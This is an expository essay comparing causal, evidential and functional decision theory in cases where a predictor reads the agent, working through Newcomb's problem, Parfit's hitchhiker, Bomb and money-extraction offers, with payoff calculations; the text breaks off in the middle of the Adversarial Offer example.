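# How causal, evidential and functional decision procedures fare when counterparties read them

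## The three decision procedures and what a counterparty can read

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what each option will bring. The standard recipe is to list each act's possible outcomes, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the results to get the act's expected utility, and choose the act with the highest total. This recipe leaves open which probabilities to use. In most choices, the reasonable candidates agree. They differ when somebody else has already formed a view of how the agent decides and acted on it, as when an employer hires only people she expects to work unsupervised, a blackmailer looks for victims who would pay, or a program inspects another program's source code before playing a game with it.

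A *reader* is a counterparty that predicts, simulates or inspects an agent's decision procedure before choosing its own behaviour. A reader can treat an agent well because of what the agent would do, but it can also use that knowledge to exploit it. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how an agent should choose when it faces readers, and about whether an agent that settles its whole plan in advance gains cooperation only by becoming easier to exploit.

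### How each procedure imagines an act

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act with the best expected outcome conditional on performing that act, so an act counts partly as evidence about the world. Under functional decision theory (FDT), the newest of the three, it chooses the output of its decision procedure that would give the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that output, including predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed FDT in *Functional Decision Theory*, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) argued for it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

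Write V for the value of the outcome and E for its expectation. Each agent picks whatever maximises its own formula:

- CDT: E(V | do(act), observation)
- EDT: E(V | act, observation)
- FDT: E(V | do(output of the procedure on this observation))

The vertical bar means "given that". An EDT agent adds the act to what it knows and updates every belief correlated with the act. The *do* in the other two formulas comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate do(act), an agent sets the act in its model of the world, recomputes the act's effects, and leaves everything else unchanged. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with someone who must pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we may suspect she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby paying $1,000 for singles. If we imagine her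 hand moved to the $1 with everything else unchanged, she ends up with $99 less.

An FDT agent performs the same surgery on the output of the mathematical function it is computing, then recomputes its own act and anything else that computes or models that function. It also treats its observation differently, using it only to identify which output to set rather than conditioning on it.

This surgery preserves *subjunctive dependence*, the relation between two things that behave alike because both compute, or accurately model, the same function. Two working calculators both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other's answer. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence, so a scribe who copies down a calculator's display depends on it both causally and subjunctively. Two calculators that both happen to be pink have no such link in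 color, since one would still be pink if the other were green. An FDT agent needs a map of these dependencies, but nobody yet has a general method for drawing one, since that means supposing that a procedure had an output it does not have.

### Newcomb's problem at 99% accuracy

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, is about the simplest case in which a counterparty reads the agent. The agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent chooses after she has done this, so its choice can't change what the boxes contain.

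An EDT agent conditions on each act. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is full with probability 0.99, which is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given two-boxing, it is full with probability 0.01, and the sum is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The agent takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT agent's first figure, a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000.)

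A CDT agent starts from some probability p that the box is full. Its choice does not affect the contents, so it uses the same p to evaluate both options. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore $1,000 better whatever p is, and whatever the box holds. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so she usually leaves the box empty, and CDT agents average $11,000.

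The FDT agent calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, but reasons differently. It imagines its procedure returning "one box". Its body then takes one box, and the predictor's model of the procedure, if accurate, has also returned "one box", so the million is there with probability 0.99. If the agent imagines its procedure returning "two boxes" instead, its expected payoff is $11,000. The agent assumes that if its output were different, the output of an accurate model would be different too, which doesn't require a signal to travel back in time.

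Defenders of CDT reply that two-boxing dominates because it is better whether the box is full or empty. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this comparison changes the act while holding the prediction fixed, which is just how a CDT agent constructs hypotheticals. One-boxing dominates if the match between prediction and act is held fixed instead. Each way of constructing hypotheticals therefore has its own dominance principle, so appealing to dominance cannot settle which way is right.

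The smoking lesion problem separates EDT from FDT even though no counterparty reads the agent. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer, while smoking itself harms nobody. If smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000, the arithmetic is the same as in Newcomb's problem, and an EDT agent that takes the correlation at face value abstains. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because the lesion is neither an effect of the act nor a model of the agent's procedure. The example is weaker than it looks, though, because EDT agents would never smoke, so a population of them could not show the correlation that leads each one to abstain. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this and recommend that philosophers abandon the case.

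Under FDT, unlike the other two theories, it matters how the reader makes her predictions. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who has no model of anyone's procedure and knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English two. On the natural interpretation, her success is a mere statistical regularity, and an FDT agent facing her takes both boxes. Abram Demski, who defends a related theory, suggested accepting that result. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the motivation for FDT, since the intuition in favour of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. He also doubts that there is any fact about whether two physical systems run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator that prints a minus sign before every positive sum may be computing a different function, or the same function in another notation. These objections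 have little practical force when the reader runs a copy of the agent's code, but considerably more when she judges by faces.

### Whether to update before choosing

The three formulas differ in whether the agent imagines its options by causes, by evidence or by subjunctive dependence, and in whether it updates on what it sees before comparing those options. These two differences are easy to confuse.

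A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows the effect of updating. The predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box. A CDT agent that sees both boxes full compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both. An EDT agent does the same, because it can already see the contents, so its choice gives it no further evidence about them. The predictor foresees this 99 times in 100 and leaves the second box empty, so these agents average $11,000. An agent that leaves the $1,000 when the second box is full and takes it when the second box is empty averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

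That agent has a good *policy*, a complete rule for what to do after each possible observation. *Updateless policy selection* means choosing the policy that looks best given one's beliefs before the observation, and following it afterward. CDT and EDT agents would gladly get the same result through precommitment, binding themselves in advance to an act they would otherwise not choose when the time came, whereas an updateless agent doesn't need to bind itself.

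*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) treats updating and imagining as separate axes, which gives six theories instead of three. It compares them on both versions of Newcomb's problem and on a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies. In that dilemma, each copy gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

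| Theory | Opaque box | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

To become updateless, an agent must evaluate decision rules instead of acts and stop conditioning on its observation. Making only the first change achieves nothing with transparent boxes, because the agent would still compare the rules only in the world where it already sees the money. The table also shows that updatelessness alone does not make a CDT agent cooperate with its copy. An updateless CDT agent one-boxes because its decision rule helps cause the prediction, but it still defects against its copy because its rule does not help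 cause the copy's rule.

An updateless EDT agent matches FDT in every column, and it needs only observed correlations between decision rules and payoffs, not a map of logical dependencies. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), which predates their taxonomy, defines separate evidential values for actions and policies, along with a causal value. FDT doesn't fit the taxonomy quite neatly, because Yudkowsky and Soares's formula selects the output for one observation at a time, but they prefer a version that selects whole policies. They think the difference matters only in problems with several agents.

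MacAskill objects that an updateless agent, judging by its earlier beliefs, would eat the avocado sandwich it once expected to like, even after tasting both and finding that it prefers hummus. Demski replies that the best policy by the earlier beliefs is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, so the agent does respond to observations. It still includes in its sum the situations that an observation has ruled out, but this makes a difference only when behaviour in one situation affects what happens in another. Demski acknowledges a disadvantage in *Coherent Care*, which is that the agent has to keep a prior, a set of beliefs from before the observation, whereas CDT and EDT agents can work from their present beliefs.

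### Act, policy or theory

Counterparties differ in what they respond to. The predictor with transparent boxes responds only to what the agent would do on seeing the second box full, not to how it would treat an empty box. If she instead tried to predict whether the agent will one-box, an agent could falsify every prediction by following the rule "take one box only if the million is missing". MacDermott and colleagues avoid this circularity by having the predictor forecast the agent's response to a stated observation, so she reads part of the decision rule rather than the eventual decision.

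A reader may also respond to an agent's whole policy. Demski mentions a variant in which the predictor checks both cases and fills the second box only for agents that would leave the $1,000 whether that box is full or empty. If she never errs, an agent that would leave the $1,000 only beside a full box finds the second box empty and gets only $1,000. An agent that would leave it in either case gets the million. It must be willing to leave the $1,000 beside an empty box, but it never has to. The variant also gives a reason to choose the whole policy at once. An agent that chooses its two outputs separately, and is certain that it would take the $1,000 in the other case, gains nothing by changing either one alone.

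Game theory already deals with acts that an agent would perform but never does, since threats and promises work this way. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that decision theory shades into game theory whenever predictors make counterfactual predictions, and that this explains why FDT and its relatives can look irrational in the unusual case where the agent must actually do what it would normally only be predicted to do.

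Finally, a reader may respond to the theory the agent follows, whatever the agent does. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), imagines a government that tortures everyone who thinks FDT correct. No act or policy would help an FDT adherent. The Alignment Forum's entry *Fair problem class* has a milder example: a patron pays $10 to an agent that chooses X over Y because X comes earlier in the alphabet, and nothing to one that chooses X because it wants the money.

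### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem *fair* if its outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in it, not on which theory produced that behaviour. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reason. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which an FDT agent with accurate beliefs does worse than a rival.

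The restriction has a purpose besides protecting FDT. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* (2026) points out that for any patron who gives $1,000,000 to CDT agents as such, one can invent another who gives it to FDT agents. If the two carry equal weight, they cancel, and only problems without such favouritism can count for or against a theory. However, equal weight is an assumption about the world. MacAskill observes that the theory a parent would want their daughter to follow depends on whom she will meet, and that if she were going where people burn FDT adherents at the stake, they would want her to follow any other theory.

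The boundary is also hard to draw. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who keeps a copy of the FDT agent and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The FDT agent always loses this game, while CDT and EDT agents might win. Yet the rule punishes only behaviour. If the copy goes left, the rule amounts to "punish whoever goes left", which sounds as fair as any other. Intuitively, one should compare the FDT agent's result with a CDT agent's result in a game that uses a copy of the CDT agent. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they do not know how to make that substitution in a principled and general way, and that fairness still lacks a satisfactory formal definition.

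In *Coherent Care*, Demski offers a partial repair by defining a decision problem as a function that may query the agent's decision procedure at several decision points but cannot read its source code. This definition allows counterparties that read acts or policies and excludes those that read theories. By itself, it does not seem to exclude the copy game, because the designer could write the FDT agent's procedure into the problem as a fixed component and compare its answers with the player's.

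In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz doubts that the notion of fairness is neutral. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the payoff depends not only on the agent's behaviour but also on the contents of the opaque box, which the agent cannot control. Schwarz thinks the sense of "depends on" that favours FDT is a peculiar one made to fit FDT. Calling a particular case fair is therefore useful for describing what its reader responds to, but it cannot support a general proof that one theory beats the others.

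### Two ways of keeping score

Claims about which agent "does best" are also ambiguous between two measures. One is the agent's average payoff over all the situations its disposition leads to, weighted by how often each occurs. The other is what each act pays in the agent's current situation. In the opaque-box problem, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000, but with the contents of the box taken as given, two-boxing pays $1,000 more. In the transparent version, the agent itself can see this conflict. The policy that averages $990,010 includes leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full, and an agent that does so gets $1,000 less than it could have.

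Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by the average utility its agents get, though MacAskill finds that they shift between utility over a lifetime, utility over repeated runs of one dilemma and utility "in practice". Schwarz compares agents within a given situation and concludes that CDT agents do better in these cases, while granting that an engineer can sensibly care about the average. The dispute over which measure should decide between the theories is unresolved, and it is sharpest in the case of Parfit's hitchhiker.

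Calculating an average across situations takes more information than judging a single situation. If we know only that an agent sees two full boxes, we cannot say how often agents of its kind see them. To work that out, we need the predictor's rule and her 99% accuracy. Demski, replying to MacAskill, concludes that nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it.

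The choice of score also determines whether the harm from being readable is counted. Because a reader moves before the agent does, a score that takes the present situation as given also takes the reader's move as given, e.g. the empty box or the blackmailer's letter. That score leaves out the harm the agent suffers from having invited the move. *Exploitability*, meaning how much worse an agent does because readers choose their behaviour to profit from what they read, therefore shows up in the average, and its size depends on which readers the agent is likely to meet.

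## Parfit's hitchhiker with a driver who can tell who will pay

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines that his car breaks down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver and promises a large reward for a lift home, which he can pay only once they get there. He never does what he believes will be worse for him, and he can't lie convincingly, since a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

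In Yudkowsky and Soares's higher-stakes version, the passenger is dying and loses the equivalent of $1,000,000 if the driver leaves him behind. The fare is $1,000. The driver cannot enforce payment once they reach the city, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and takes only passengers who agree to visit a cash machine on arrival. Yudkowsky points out in *Parfit's Hitchhiker* that, unlike the alien predictors common in this literature, she has an ordinary motive for reading people, because she wants to be paid without going to small claims court.

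### At the cash machine

Count death in the desert as $0 and survival as $1,000,000, and suppose the passenger has reached the city.

If the hitchhiker is a CDT agent, he refuses to pay. The ride is over, so nothing he does now can affect it, and he would have $999,000 if he paid and $1,000,000 if he refused.

An EDT passenger also refuses to pay, although EDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem. He already knows that the driver rescued him, just as an agent facing transparent boxes already sees the money, so the probability of the rescue is 1 whether he pays or not. His expected outcomes are again $999,000 if he pays and $1,000,000 if he refuses.

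A change to the story confirms that the EDT agent refuses to pay because he has already seen that he got the ride. Suppose the passenger must authorise or refuse the payment while blindfolded, before he learns whether the driver took him, and the bank pays out only if he arrives. The driver predicts this choice. Authorising is now evidence that he got the ride, so an EDT agent authorises. A CDT agent still refuses. He uses the same probability r of having got the ride for both options, so he compares r × $999,000 for authorising with r × $1,000,000 for refusing.

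An FDT agent at the machine considers what would follow if its procedure returned "pay" on observing that it is in the city. The driver's forecast depends on that output, so she would have offered the ride with probability 0.99, for an expected payoff of 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010. If the procedure returned "refuse", she would have offered the ride only by mistake, with probability 0.01, for an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The agent therefore pays, because it counts the possibility of being left in the desert even though it knows it has reached the city.

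Yudkowsky thinks that timeless decision theory, FDT's predecessor, also gets the passenger home, even without its updateless extension. That seems to conflict with the taxonomy of MacDermott and colleagues, in which updateful FDT takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem and so, by the same reasoning, would refuse to pay. The results differ because their updateful agent conditions on being in the city before it imagines its options, whereas Yudkowsky's agent imagines a different output without holding fixed that it is in the city.

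The driver can tell whether the passenger will pay without running a model of his decision procedure. In Yudkowsky's description, what the procedure would output in the city determines both whether the passenger pays and what he can't help knowing in the desert about whether he will. The driver reads that knowledge in his face, so her prediction still depends on his procedure. If she instead trusted people because they had kind eyes, an FDT agent would have no more reason to pay her than to one-box when a predictor bases its prediction on nationality.

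This leaves a loophole, because a passenger who sincerely but wrongly believes he will pay is not lying. He would get the ride 99% of the time, keep his $1,000 and average $990,000, which is $990 better than an honest payer. Yudkowsky and Soares close the loophole by assuming the agents are smart enough to know what they would do on arrival. Parfit closes it by stipulating that he would not believe himself trustworthy unless it were true.

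How good must the driver be? Write V for the value of survival, c for the fare and p for her accuracy, and assume that she is equally good at recognising payers and refusers. Paying averages p(V − c) and refusing averages (1 − p)V. Paying is the better policy when

p(V − c) > (1 − p)V, that is, when p > V/(2V − c).

With these numbers the threshold is 1,000,000/1,999,000, or about 50.03%, so a driver only slightly more accurate than a coin toss is enough. If she errs more in one direction than the other, her chance of rescuing a payer divided by her chance of rescuing a refuser must exceed V/(V − c), or about 1.001. A higher fare raises the accuracy threshold, which reaches two-thirds at $500,000. A driver who sets the fare after reading her passenger poses a further problem.

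### The same choice with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares regard paying the driver as exactly equivalent to one-boxing in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, and comparing the two cases supports their view.

| | Hitchhiker | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The reader's favour | a ride | $1,000,000 in the second box |
| She grants it if she predicts that the agent | would pay $1,000 in the city | would leave $1,000 beside a full box |
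| Favour granted, agent gives up the $1,000 | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Favour granted, agent keeps the $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Favour withheld | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average for agents that would give it up | $989,010 | $990,010 |
| Average for agents that would keep it | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Every outcome with the boxes is worth $1,000 more than the matching outcome in the desert, because an agent that finds the second box empty can still take the first. Adding the same sum to every outcome cannot change which policy is better, and the gap between the policies' averages is $979,010 in both cases.

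The only real difference is that an agent who finds the second box empty still has a choice to make, while a passenger left in the desert does not. Yudkowsky and Soares write q for the probability that the agent takes both boxes in that case. An agent who one-boxes when the second box is full then averages $990,000 + $10q, and one who two-boxes averages $10,010 + $990q. The table uses q = 1, but one-boxing is far ahead for any q.

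Even so, some philosophers want to pay the driver but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing influences these intuitions, since the first story draws attention to death in the desert and the second to money in a box. They also mention the moral overtones of cheating someone who has saved your life, and conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust.

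The moral overtones of the case may explain more of the intuition in favour of paying than FDT's defenders allow. If the passenger would mind breaking his promise more than losing $1,000, he will pay even as a CDT agent, and the driver can see that he will. Newcomb's problem gives him no similar moral reason to leave money in a box. For a world like ours, Schwarz recommends building a CDT agent that cares what happens to others. He accepts that it would still take both boxes, since that situation practically never arises. Yudkowsky excludes this solution by asking what a perfectly selfish agent would do. That is a legitimate question, but it makes the common intuition in favour of paying weak evidence for FDT, because people who have it may well not be picturing a selfish passenger.

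### Binding oneself before and after the driver looks

Suppose the passenger could sign an irrevocable order for his bank to pay the driver before the driver looks at him. A CDT agent would sign, because signing causes the driver to expect payment. This raises the passenger's average payoff from $10,000 to $989,010, so he would pay anything less than $979,010 to be able to sign. Resolving to pay the driver would not be enough. Parfit considers the suggestion that the passenger could just decide to keep his promise, and replies that he cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do.

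A CDT agent gains nothing by signing the order after the driver has decided. If the car is already moving, signing only costs him $1,000. If she has studied his face but not yet announced her decision, he still treats it as settled, so signing can only lose him money. An EDT agent would sign while waiting for the decision, because signing is evidence that she saw a payer, but he would not sign once he knew he had the ride.

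The same thing happens with agents that can rewrite themselves. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT recommends that such an agent stop using CDT in future dilemmas but keep using it in any Newcomb-like problem already under way. Yudkowsky (2010) had argued in *Timeless Decision Theory* that causal and evidential agents would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems if they could. For a causal agent, that class excludes problems in which the counterparty has already read the agent.

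Offers of binding also help answer an old defence of two-boxing, which compares the one-boxer to somebody who gives up smoking in the hope of not having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two contracts, one that binds it to take one box and takes effect before the prediction, and another that binds it not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. The agent would accept the first and reject the second, since only the first improves its prospects. So the two problems differ by CDT's own standards, provided the offer comes early enough.

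### The arguments for paying

Yudkowsky and Soares give three arguments for one-boxing with transparent boxes, and all three apply equally to paying the driver. The first, from precommitment, is that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to act predictably as though one had. An FDT agent gets the benefit of the bank order without needing a bank, a fee or advance notice. They add that one would expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use, which CDT does not.

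Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, denies that an act is rational just because it was rational to bind oneself to it. He describes a robber who threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he opens his safe. Opening it wouldn't protect them, because the family could still identify the robber's car. Parfit takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, so that threats no longer work on him and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not, such as burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

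This shows that an act can be irrational even if it comes from a disposition worth having, but it doesn't quite refute Yudkowsky and Soares. Parfit would have bound himself to keep the safe shut, but he would never have bound himself to burn his manuscripts, which is an unwanted side effect of the drug. The passenger would have bound himself to pay, which is the act in dispute.

Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with a stronger objection, originally about two versions of the theory that rational people pursue their own interests. Applied here, the objection is that even if CDT implies that people should become FDT agents, this does not show that paying is rational. If CDT is true, FDT is false, because the two disagree about what to do at the cash machine, and if CDT is false, its recommendation gives FDT no support. Parfit also does not accept that a correct theory has to recommend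 itself. A theory on which people should make their lives go well can imply both that they should become trustworthy and that the eventual payment is irrational, without failing on its own terms.

Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. An EDT agent does expect this when the boxes are transparent, where it averages $11,000. If it wore a blindfold and the predictor forecast its blindfolded choice, it would average $990,000, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. An FDT agent would pay nothing for it. It gains $10 on average from seeing the boxes, because it can collect the $1,000 when the predictor wrongly leaves the second box empty.

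This argument is much weaker against CDT. A CDT agent takes both boxes and averages $11,000 with or without the blindfold, so removing the blindfold doesn't hurt it. The principle is also less secure than it sounds. I. J. Good argued for it in a 1967 paper, but Schwarz has discussed counterexamples to Good's theorem. When a reader is involved, the EDT agent does worse because the predictor foresees how the agent will use the information, not because of a defect in the information.

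Yudkowsky and Soares put most weight on the last argument, the one from utility, and think it gives the other two their force. Passengers who follow FDT get more of what they want, while those who would give in to the temptation not to pay are left to die in the desert.

Schwarz answers that this depends on how one measures success. Out of 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, the driver brings an average of 990 payers and 10 refusers to the city. Averaged over everyone in each group, payers end up $979,010 better off than refusers. Among those who reach the cash machine, however, each refuser leaves with $1,000 more than each payer. Schwarz would compare theories by their results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how those problems came about. On that test, it doesn't matter that so few refusers reach the machine. He grants that he cannot prove this test is better.

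One reader of Schwarz's post objected that if predictors are perfect, the situations in which CDT agents come out ahead are impossible, because a perfect driver would never take a refuser to the cash machine. Schwarz replied that he had fallible predictors in mind, and a 99% accurate driver would indeed rescue ten of 1,000 refusers. He is right that a passenger already at the machine always leaves with more money by refusing. But an FDT agent can accept this without treating the driver's prediction as fixed, just as it can accept dominance in Newcomb's problem. Someone deciding what sort of passenger to be would have little reason to choose refusing when 990 of the 1,000 refusers die.

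Schwarz also doubts that FDT agents always do better on average. In a case he calls Procreation, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children and ends up worse off than a CDT agent, who stays childless.

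No one in this story reads anyone else's decision procedure, but the man, like the passenger, gives something up for a benefit he already has. Whether FDT agents do worse on average depends on whether the average includes people who were never born, and it isn't obvious that it should include them. FDT's defenders have a stronger case with the hitchhiker, because the refusers whom the driver rejects are actual people who die.

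### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a harder case, in which an agent that follows the best policy dies. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and whoever takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that it would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never meet another reader, so it has no reputation to protect.

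CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes Left, because if its procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned "Left" too, and the agent would almost certainly have found the box empty and saved $100.

Taking Left has a far lower average loss. Let D be the dollar equivalent of burning to death. An agent that would take Left even with a bomb in it loses D/10²⁴ on average, whereas an agent that would take Right loses almost exactly $100. Left is the better policy unless D exceeds $10²⁶. If D is $1,000,000, the figure used for the hitchhiker's death, the expected loss from the policy of taking Left is a billionth of a billionth of a dollar.

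MacAskill considers taking Left a much worse recommendation than any that CDT or EDT gives. He also thinks it violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act that brings the most utility. He thinks a similar principle for near-certainty would serve as well if someone objects that nobody is ever entirely certain.

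Paying the driver violates Guaranteed Payoffs too, because the passenger at the cash machine is certain that he will leave with $1,000,000 if he keeps the fare and $999,000 if he pays it. Anyone who rejects Left because of this principle must also keep the fare and take both transparent boxes. Someone who would pay the driver but refuse to burn needs a different reason for rejecting Left.

People may react more strongly to Bomb because the two cases distribute losses differently. Passengers disposed to pay usually do pay, after receiving something worth a thousand times the fare. When the driver misjudges them, they die in the desert without having any choice to make. Agents disposed to take Left almost never meet a bomb, but the rare agent that does has received nothing from its policy and bears the whole loss. This difference doesn't change which policy has the better average outcome.

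In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski defends the recommendation to take Left, arguing that the problem statement implies that things could have gone otherwise, and that Left is optimal given those chances.

Another commenter points out that MacAskill does not specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty Left box, the difficulty disappears, because the best policy is to take Left when it is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The simulation takes Left, so the predictor leaves out the bomb. In the one case in a trillion trillion where the predictor errs, the agent takes Right, pays $100 and lives.

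If the simulation did see a bomb, then an agent looking at a bomb cannot tell whether it is simulated or real. A selfish agent might take Right, reasoning that its choice doesn't matter if it is in the simulation, which will end anyway, but that Left will kill it if it is real. The commenter says that updateless decision theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it assigns values to whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". An agent following the theory therefore in effect cares about its copies. The commenter sees this as a possible problem for applying the theory to humans, who plausibly do have such selfish values, but not for building an AI, which could do without them. Someone replies that even the selfish agent, before opening its eyes, would want to commit itself to Left. The commenter agrees but says that the agent did not actually do so.

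Parfit had used a similar case in 2001 against the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that it is rational to act on a disposition that is good for you to have. Two people who can read each other live on a desert island, and one starts making threats to enslave the other. The other becomes someone who ignores threats, which is his only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the threatener says he will blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Ignoring threats was the best disposition to acquire, but Parfit thinks it would be irrational to ignore this threat and die.

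### FDT as a theory of what to commit to

The two camps may be answering different questions. Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes that decision theory concerns which choices are rational, while FDT and its relatives (much discussed on the forum LessWrong) concern how to commit one's future self to irrational choices. Everyone agrees that the passenger should bind himself if he gets the chance. Schmied suggests making a single commitment now that covers all cases, which is to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. A passenger who did this before entering the desert pays at the cash machine, though he wishes he could walk away. In practice he behaves like an FDT agent, but he doesn't have to believe that his choice controls the past or that paying is rational.

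MacAskill takes a similar position. He would use CDT to evaluate acts, dispositions and everything else separately, by their effects. Under this "global" CDT, refusing to pay can be the right act even though it is right to be the sort of person who pays. He thinks it misleading to call this rational irrationality, because no single thing is both rational and irrational when a rational disposition leads to an irrational act.

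This reading makes FDT easier to accept, but it gives up Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a rational agent pays. The first commenter on Schmied's essay objects for that reason. The commenter cares more about what counts as "rational" than about winning acceptance for particular recommendations, and thinks it is too early to abandon hope of a theory on which one should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied answers that rationality might have two facets, one concerned with decisions and one with commitments. Schmied offers the commitment reading mainly as a way to get the two camps talking, and does not defend it as the final truth.

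CDT also remains defensible as an account of acts. A CDT agent would bind itself if it could do so in time, so causal reasoning supports the general commitment. MacAskill adds that if FDT is about which procedure to run, it is odd to compare it with CDT and EDT as though all three were rival standards for judging acts. He expects the best procedure for an agent with limited computing power to be far messier than any of the three theories.

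Suppose a passenger who never committed to anything got his ride because the driver, who has a 1% error rate, misread him, and he first hears of FDT at the cash machine. FDT recommends that he pay if it is a theory of rational choice, but if it is a theory of commitment it can no longer help him, because the driver has already read him and a new commitment could only cost him $1,000. Schmied thinks people can mostly ignore this difference, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough before they commit for it to matter.

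Finally, a commitment made in the desert must still hold when the passenger reaches town. Parfit observes that being trustworthy is in our interest while we negotiate an agreement, but that when the time comes to keep it, we may do better to lose the disposition, if only for long enough to break the promise. A passenger who could do that would not fool the driver, who would foresee the lapse. So the commitment is worth having only if it holds even when the agent would be better off without it, as in Bomb.

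Schmied retells that case with a predictor who forecasts how the agent will respond to seeing the bomb, which removes the doubt about what the simulation saw. The protagonist weeps, reaches for the safe box, cannot bear to betray a past self, and takes Left. Schmied considers it an empirical question whether a real person could do this. A commenter on the essay suggested another ending, in which the protagonist wonders whether the commitment was ever strong enough, reflects that the predictor would have known, and takes the safe box. The commenter's ending is more likely, because even someone who began with only one chance in a million of taking the safe box should, on seeing the bomb, put the odds that he will take it at about 10¹⁸ to 1.

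## Two offers that take money from causal and evidential agents

Hitchhikers who follow CDT or EDT die in the desert because a driver who can read them drives on. Other counterparties who can read such agents have reason to seek them out. Philosophers have devised one offer that takes money from CDT agents and another that takes money from EDT agents. In both cases, the agent could keep its money by declining.

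### Two boxes at a dollar each

In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent misses out on a million dollars but doesn't lose money. It expects the opaque box to be empty, so it would never pay more than $1,000 to take part. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case, called Adversarial Offer, in which a CDT agent voluntarily accepts a deal that loses it money.

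A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. So if she predicted he would take the first box, only the second holds money, and if she predicted he would take neither, both do. Buyer and seller agree that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and he cannot randomise his choice in a way she can't foresee.

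Suppose the buyer follows CDT. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities he gives to her having predicted the first and the second box, and p₀ for the probability that she predicted no purchase. Each box holds money unless she predicted that he would take it:

- chance that the first box holds $3: p₀ + p₂
- chance that the second box holds $3: p₀ + p₁

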